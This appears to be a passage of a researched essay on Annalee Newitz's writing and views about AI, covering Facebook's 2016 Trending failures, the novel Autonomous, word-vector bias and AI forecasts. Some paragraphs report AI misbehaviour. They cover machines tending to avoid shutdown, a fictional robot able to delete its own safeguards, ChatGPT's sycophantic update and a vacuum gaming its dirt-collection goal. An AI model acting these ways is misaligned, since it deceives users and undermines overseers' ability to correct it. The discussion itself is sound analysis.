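In August 2016, while Newitz was at Ars Technica, Facebook tried to rely less on human judgement in Trending, a list of popular news topics shown beside the main feed. Ars Technica covered the episode, but it is unconfirmed whether Newitz wrote the report. Software proposed the topics, and a team of contractors in New York, most of them journalists, decided which to publish, chose sources and wrote short descriptions. That spring, former workers had told Gizmodo that the team could be biased against right-wing sources. Facebook denied any systematic bias, according to The Ringer, but it overhauled the list in response.

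On Friday 26 August Facebook fired the whole team. By Sunday night Trending was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for being a "traitor". The story came from Endingthefed.com, which Slate called a dubious propaganda site, and millions of people probably saw it before Facebook took it down.

People had approved the Kelly topic, so the failure was not simply the result of replacing people with an algorithm. A spokeswoman told Slate that Facebook's new review team accepted the topic because there were enough relevant articles and posts about it. The reviewers were supposed to check that each topic was tied to a "real-world event", but The Ringer found that they checked that posts about Kelly existed, not whether the posts were true. The algorithm was apparently the same one Facebook had used before.

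The larger change was in what Facebook asked people to do. Three of the dismissed contractors told Slate that they used to remove a lot of junk. One estimated that the team rejected four or five topics for every one it published. Another thought that about 20 of every 50 suggestions matched real news events, and that even then the software's top sources were often unreliable. The three had just lost their jobs, but they spoke separately and agreed on the main points. In the old version they could replace a bad source with a better one, but one of them said that reviewers in the new version could only approve or reject a topic.

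The simple reading is still partly right, because Facebook wanted its staff to make fewer individual decisions and relied more on the software's choice of sources, though the software had hardly improved. The old team would probably have stopped the Kelly story, since checking sources was part of its job. A new team with the same powers and an instruction to check whether stories were true might have stopped it too.

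More false stories followed. The Washington Post recorded what was trending every hour from 31 August to 22 September. *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem* (Ingram, 2016) reports that the newspaper found five stories that were "indisputably fake" and three that were "profoundly inaccurate", or about one every three days. Without a matching count from the editors' time, it is hard to say how much worse the list had become.

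In January 2017 Facebook began choosing Trending topics partly by how many publishers were covering them, which made it harder for a hoax from a single site to qualify. It removed Trending in June 2018, saying the list had produced less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers on average.

By then Facebook was also working with outside fact-checkers, who had started reviewing suspected hoaxes in December 2016. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would end that programme in the United States, and in March it began testing Community Notes there. Users write notes that add context to a post, and Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Contributors can say that a story is false, whereas the 2016 review team's rules did not require it to consider this. But a correct note may never appear if those raters can't agree on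 it, and a published note doesn't reduce a post's reach, whereas a fact-checker's verdict used to.

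## Science fiction as a way to think about AI

While writing for Ars Technica, Newitz also co-hosted Ars Technica Live, a free monthly series of interviews held in front of an audience in an Oakland bar. It began on 20 April 2016. According to the events site GayCities, Newitz and a colleague, Cyrus Farivar, would talk informally with a guest, the audience could ask questions, and the episode would appear on Ars Technica a week later. The first guest was Krish Seetah, a Stanford anthropologist and former butcher, who talked about the history of eating meat. In May the hosts spoke to a law professor, Elizabeth Joh, who posted the episode as *Surveillance technology has advanced far beyond the laws that govern it* (2016).

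The series later moved from Longitude, a tiki bar, to Eli's Mile High Club, which had a punk atmosphere and graffiti in the toilets that made Newitz "feel at home". They told Alameda Magazine that they chose guests to cover "various areas of nerdom". A large crowd came to hear the security researcher Morgan Marquis-Boire just after an election, because people were worried about government surveillance.

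AI was therefore one subject among many. In episode 25, from 2018, Newitz and the novelist Robin Sloan discussed realistic AI in fiction and writing with AI. Sloan had built a tool that suggests how to continue a sentence, and he compared using it to having "a deranged but very well-read parrot on your shoulder". *Writing with the machine*, his post from May 2016, describes how he connected a text editor to a recurrent neural network, the same general kind of program that wrote *Sunspring*. He had learned some of the tricks from Ross Goodwin's essay. He trained the network on about 149 million characters from two old science fiction magazines, *Galaxy* and *IF*, including advertisements and scanning errors. When the writer presses the tab key, the editor sends the network a piece of the text and shows the continuation it returns.

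Sloan wanted to make writing harder and the results stranger, and he admitted that the tool wasn't yet worth the effort. In *Screenshots*, Groth (2018) noted that Sloan distinguished it from bots that produce bizarre text for laughs on social media. In *Making the Music of the Mazg*, Rendle quotes him preferring "machine learning" to "artificial intelligence" because "there's really nothing intelligent about it". The writer accepts or rejects every phrase, so Goodwin's comparison with a piano suits Sloan's tool better than it suited *Sunspring*.

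Jamie Aylward was less sure it would stay that way. In *the ghostwriter in the machine* (2018), an essay for the bookshop Adobe Books, Aylward pointed out that Alexandre Dumas used assistants to fill in his outlines and that the thriller writer James Patterson still works with a team of co-authors. Aylward thought a tool like Sloan's could easily turn into the thing Sloan said he was "absolutely 100% not talking about", and give everybody the help that only successful authors used to get. That was a good prediction, since chatbots now draft whole stories on request.

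### *Autonomous* and the open letter

Newitz tried to write realistic AI in *Autonomous*, which came out in September 2017. In Literary Hub's *Annalee Newitz is Imagining the Future of Work*, they said they had interviewed roboticists, neuroscientists, economists and patent experts for the novel. It is set in 2144, when companies can own both robots and people under contracts of indenture. Paladin, a military robot, has thoughts and feelings but must obey orders. A few robots are autonomous. In an interview with *Lightspeed* magazine, Newitz compared autonomy to a password that gives a robot "root access on its own consciousness". The robot can then examine its own programs, change them or install new ones.

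Newitz said in the same interview that they wanted to show what would happen if people followed the open letter on AI from "Elon Musk and his friends". They took this to mean building AI "in such a way that we control their every move and thought". Newitz told HuffPost's *The Price of Freedom* that extreme limits on AI could be called "preemptive enslavement".

The letter's signatories asked for something milder. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute first released in January 2015, is a short appeal for more research on making AI reliable and useful to society. More than 8,000 people signed it, including Musk, Stephen Hawking, many leading AI researchers and io9's George Dvorsky. The line closest to Newitz's description is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

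The list of research topics behind the letter gives Newitz's description more support. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, proposed work on "meaningful human control" of some safety-critical machines, especially vehicles and weapons. They also wanted systems that would not resist being switched off or given a new purpose. They reasoned that a machine choosing the best way to finish a task will tend to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish the task once it is off. They hoped that a future theory might let engineers prove that a system could not perform "certain kinds of reasoning", which does sound like control over thought.

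But Russell and colleagues also suggested that AI could learn what people value by watching how they behave, which is very different from dictating everything it does. Newitz's objection was exaggerated but had some basis.

The novel's idea of autonomy is close to a case that worried the researchers, who singled out systems that modify themselves, possibly many times, as especially hard to check. One obstacle comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that a powerful system of formal logic can't, in the obvious way, prove that another system like it is reliable. A robot with root access could also delete its own safeguards. Newitz likened gaining autonomy to a child growing up and questioning what its parents taught it, but a child can't change its own character as quickly as such a robot could.

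The letter also probably didn't inspire the novel. Newitz told *Lightspeed* that they had started writing "way back in 2010", about five years before anyone signed the letter. More likely, the letter helped Newitz sharpen an existing draft. That would fit what they told HuffPost, that the book was first called *Pirate vs. Robot* and that the title *Autonomous*, which tied its themes together, came very late in the revisions.

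### Does servitude require a mind?

The plain version of Newitz's objection requires that the AI have interests of its own, such as avoiding pain or choosing its work. Controlling a dishwasher's every move doesn't enslave it, because nothing matters to a dishwasher. A novel can take an AI's interests for granted. Newitz tells much of *Autonomous* from Paladin's point of view, and readers who have shared Paladin's confusion will not wonder whether it has interests. The book is good at showing what servitude might be like for such a machine, but it doesn't help us decide whether a real machine has interests.

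Newitz made a more careful version of the argument when they asked HuffPost's interviewer what would happen if a sentient AI were so unlike a human that nobody noticed it was alive: "What if it's in pain?" This version assumes only a reasonable chance that AI will have interests and some doubt about whether people could tell. A society that had built its laws and businesses around owning AI would then have strong reasons not to investigate whether AI had interests.

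Joanna Bryson, whose work on prejudice Newitz admires, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She argued that because people design robots and are responsible for what those robots become, people should avoid making any to which they would owe moral obligations. She and Newitz could agree that owning a person is wrong, but they differ on whether designers can be relied on not to make a robot that is a person. Bryson's advice is of little use if a mind could appear without anybody intending or recognising it.

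An AI might also be built to enjoy obeying. In the novel, Paladin receives a temporary autonomy key and discovers that its makers programmed its devotion to Eliasz, the human agent it works with. If an owner programs a robot to be content, its contentment is weak evidence that it consents. Still, not every restriction on AI is a form of slavery. Humans have interests too, and they accept laws, locked doors and quarantine. A safeguard that stops a robot killing people is easier to defend than a contract that gives a company all the robot's labour. Obedience can also endanger other people, as when Paladin helps Eliasz torture and kill because its owners want patents enforced.

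The novel contains another objection, about what owning robots does to people. Nussbaum describes how the novel's laws developed in *A Political History of the Future*. Companies claimed ten years of a robot's labour to recover the cost of making it, and usually found ways to keep it longer. After a decade of court battles, humans also gained the right to become indentured, because if "human-equivalent beings could be indentured, why not humans themselves?" That reasoning depends on the law treating robots as the equals of people. A society that regarded robots as appliances would have no such precedent, but its employers could still press human workers to behave more like machines to compete, whether or not the machines felt anything.

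### Bryson's evidence on prejudice

Newitz also claimed that AI picks up prejudice from human data. Crediting Bryson's influence, they told *Lightspeed* that "an algorithm is only as good as its dataset" and that a dataset made by people "will be packed with human prejudices".

Bryson's best-known evidence is a study with Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan, published in *Science* in April 2017. They examined word vectors, which are lists of numbers that software calculates for each word from the words that appear near it, in this case across some 840 billion words of text from the web. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

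To test whether the vectors linked flowers with pleasantness, the researchers gave each flower and insect a score:

s(w) = average cos(w, pleasant words) − average cos(w, unpleasant words)

Here w is the word being scored. They then compared the two groups:

d = (average s for flowers − average s for insects) / standard deviation of all the scores

Suppose that "rose" scores 0.12, "tulip" 0.04, "moth" 0.02 and "wasp" −0.10. The flowers average 0.08 and the insects −0.04, so the gap is 0.12. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the four scores are, is about 0.08. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives a d of about 1.5. With two groups of equal size, d can't go above 2.

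The real result for flowers and insects was 1.50. When the researchers replaced them with names common among white and Black Americans, the white names were closer to the pleasant words, with a d of 1.41. Psychologists had found the same pattern in people by timing how quickly they sorted words into pairs of categories. The researchers also found that the more strongly the vectors linked a job with women, the larger the share of women in that job in the United States tended to be, with a correlation of 0.90.

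This strongly supports Newitz's claim, but it also complicates the word "prejudice". The same method picked up a harmless preference for flowers, a racial bias and a fairly accurate record of who does which job, and the vectors contain nothing to distinguish them. The associations come from ordinary writing, so the programmers don't have to be biased themselves. Further training on people's ratings can suppress a chatbot's offensive replies, but it doesn't remove the problem, since raters have assumptions too.

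Newitz went further than Bryson's evidence when they said that biased data is why the robots in *Autonomous* are "just as confused and neurotic as humans". Word vectors can be racially biased without having feelings.

### Human-equivalent AI in a century

Newitz set the novel more than a century ahead and still thought they had cheated. They told *Lightspeed* that they didn't think a hundred years would be enough to create human-equivalent AI. "I'm not ruling it out, but I think it may take a lot longer", they said, because "we barely understand our own brains". They told HuffPost that it might never happen.

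The forecast is stronger than the reason given for it. Engineers have made great progress in AI without understanding the brain, mostly by training large networks on large amounts of data, and they don't fully understand those networks either. Ignorance about the brain would matter more if a human-like mind had to be a close copy of a human brain, and nobody knows whether it does.

AI's abilities have grown much faster than the forecast suggested. METR, a group that evaluates AI, reported in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people, had roughly doubled every seven months since 2019. That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI has advanced much further in both fields since.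 Robots have improved too. In his novel *Sourdough*, Sloan emphasized that robot arms couldn't crack an egg like a cook. In 2026 he told Newitz on the KQED podcast *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz* that a company in Palo Alto now had arms cracking eggs.

A century now looks far too long if "human-equivalent" means able to do most intellectual work, but Newitz used a different test. They told *Lightspeed* that they would consider a robot human-equivalent "when it can make emotional and ethical mistakes just like humans do". A model could prove theorems without passing that test. METR's figures measure how often a model succeeds at a task, so they don't show whether it fails in the way Newitz described.

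The test depends heavily on what "just like" means. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. A friend who wanted to be liked might make the same mistake, but OpenAI partly blamed training that gave too much weight to users' approval, which could produce flattery without any wish to be liked. Chatbots already pass parts of the test if it concerns only behaviour. But if the machine must also care about the person when it makes the mistake, the test is about whether it has a mind, and we can't determine that by watching its mistakes.

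### Newitz's views in 2025 and 2026

Newitz returned to these questions in *Automatic Noodle* (2025), a novella about four robots who open a noodle restaurant in San Francisco after California wins independence. The robots are allowed to work but not to own property or form a union.

In interviews since, Newitz has applied the same argument about servitude to AI companies. On 14 August, in *Dream Machines revs up*, Sloan (2026) announced the podcast he hosts with Alexis Madrigal. Newitz told KQED on the podcast that most companies making large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had a business plan that amounted to creating people and trading them. Newitz called this an attempt to "reinvent slavery", but was not convinced that today's models were people.

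Newitz also still has doubts about human-equivalent AI, but for a different reason. In a mid-2026 interview with Worthington, *Robot Futures with Annalee Newitz*, they defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a human-equivalent consciousness. They thought it "very unlikely" to emerge from large language models and gave no date. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work and doesn't mention consciousness, so a company could meet that definition without creating a conscious being it could enslave.

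Newitz was more dismissive of the danger of losing control. They called the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paperclips, "literally the dumbest science-fiction story ever", and said it was not going to happen. The thought experiment is meant to show that a capable machine can do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, though it would probably make a poor story. Russell and colleagues gave a household example of such a goal, a robot vacuum cleaner meant to collect as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt.

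In 2017 Newitz worried that people would overlook a machine mind because it seemed too strange. Chatbots have made it easier to make the opposite mistake and see a mind that isn't there, since they sound human whether or not they have one. Newitz told KQED they were "a ruthless anthropomorphizer" who could feel compassion for a microphone, but they felt much less for ChatGPT. They borrowed the linguist Emily Bender's phrase "stochastic parrot", meaning a program that strings words together by probability, and suggested that language may be less special than writers like to think. If so, fluent conversation is poor evidence of a mind, though it isn't evidence against one.

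Newitz's views on jobs are harder to reconcile. In KQED's *Exploited Robots and a Commitment to Community Populate 2060's San Francisco*, Newitz said of the new arrivals in their story, "They're not here to take our jobs." They were using robots as a metaphor for immigrants, which works well as a plea for welcoming strangers but is misleading as a description of automation, because an immigrant earns wages and spends them, whereas a company that owns a robot keeps whatever the robot earns. *Autonomous* was more realistic, because in that book owning robots makes life worse for human workers.

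By mid-2026 Newitz was speaking about workers more directly. They told Worthington that arguing over rights for a future AGI was "a distraction from a conversation around worker rights", and that rules for AI should start from how employers treat people. Worthington opened the episode with Amazon's plan to automate 75% of its operations. Newitz's view of work had softened since 2017, when they told Literary Hub that it "warps our minds and destroys our emotional lives"; they now said there was nothing bad about work unless someone was forced to do it.

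On the podcast with Sloan, Newitz said they had heard programmers lament that AI now did the things programmers had trained to do. Newitz still found the technology exciting, and compared it to giving someone in the nineteenth century a calculator.
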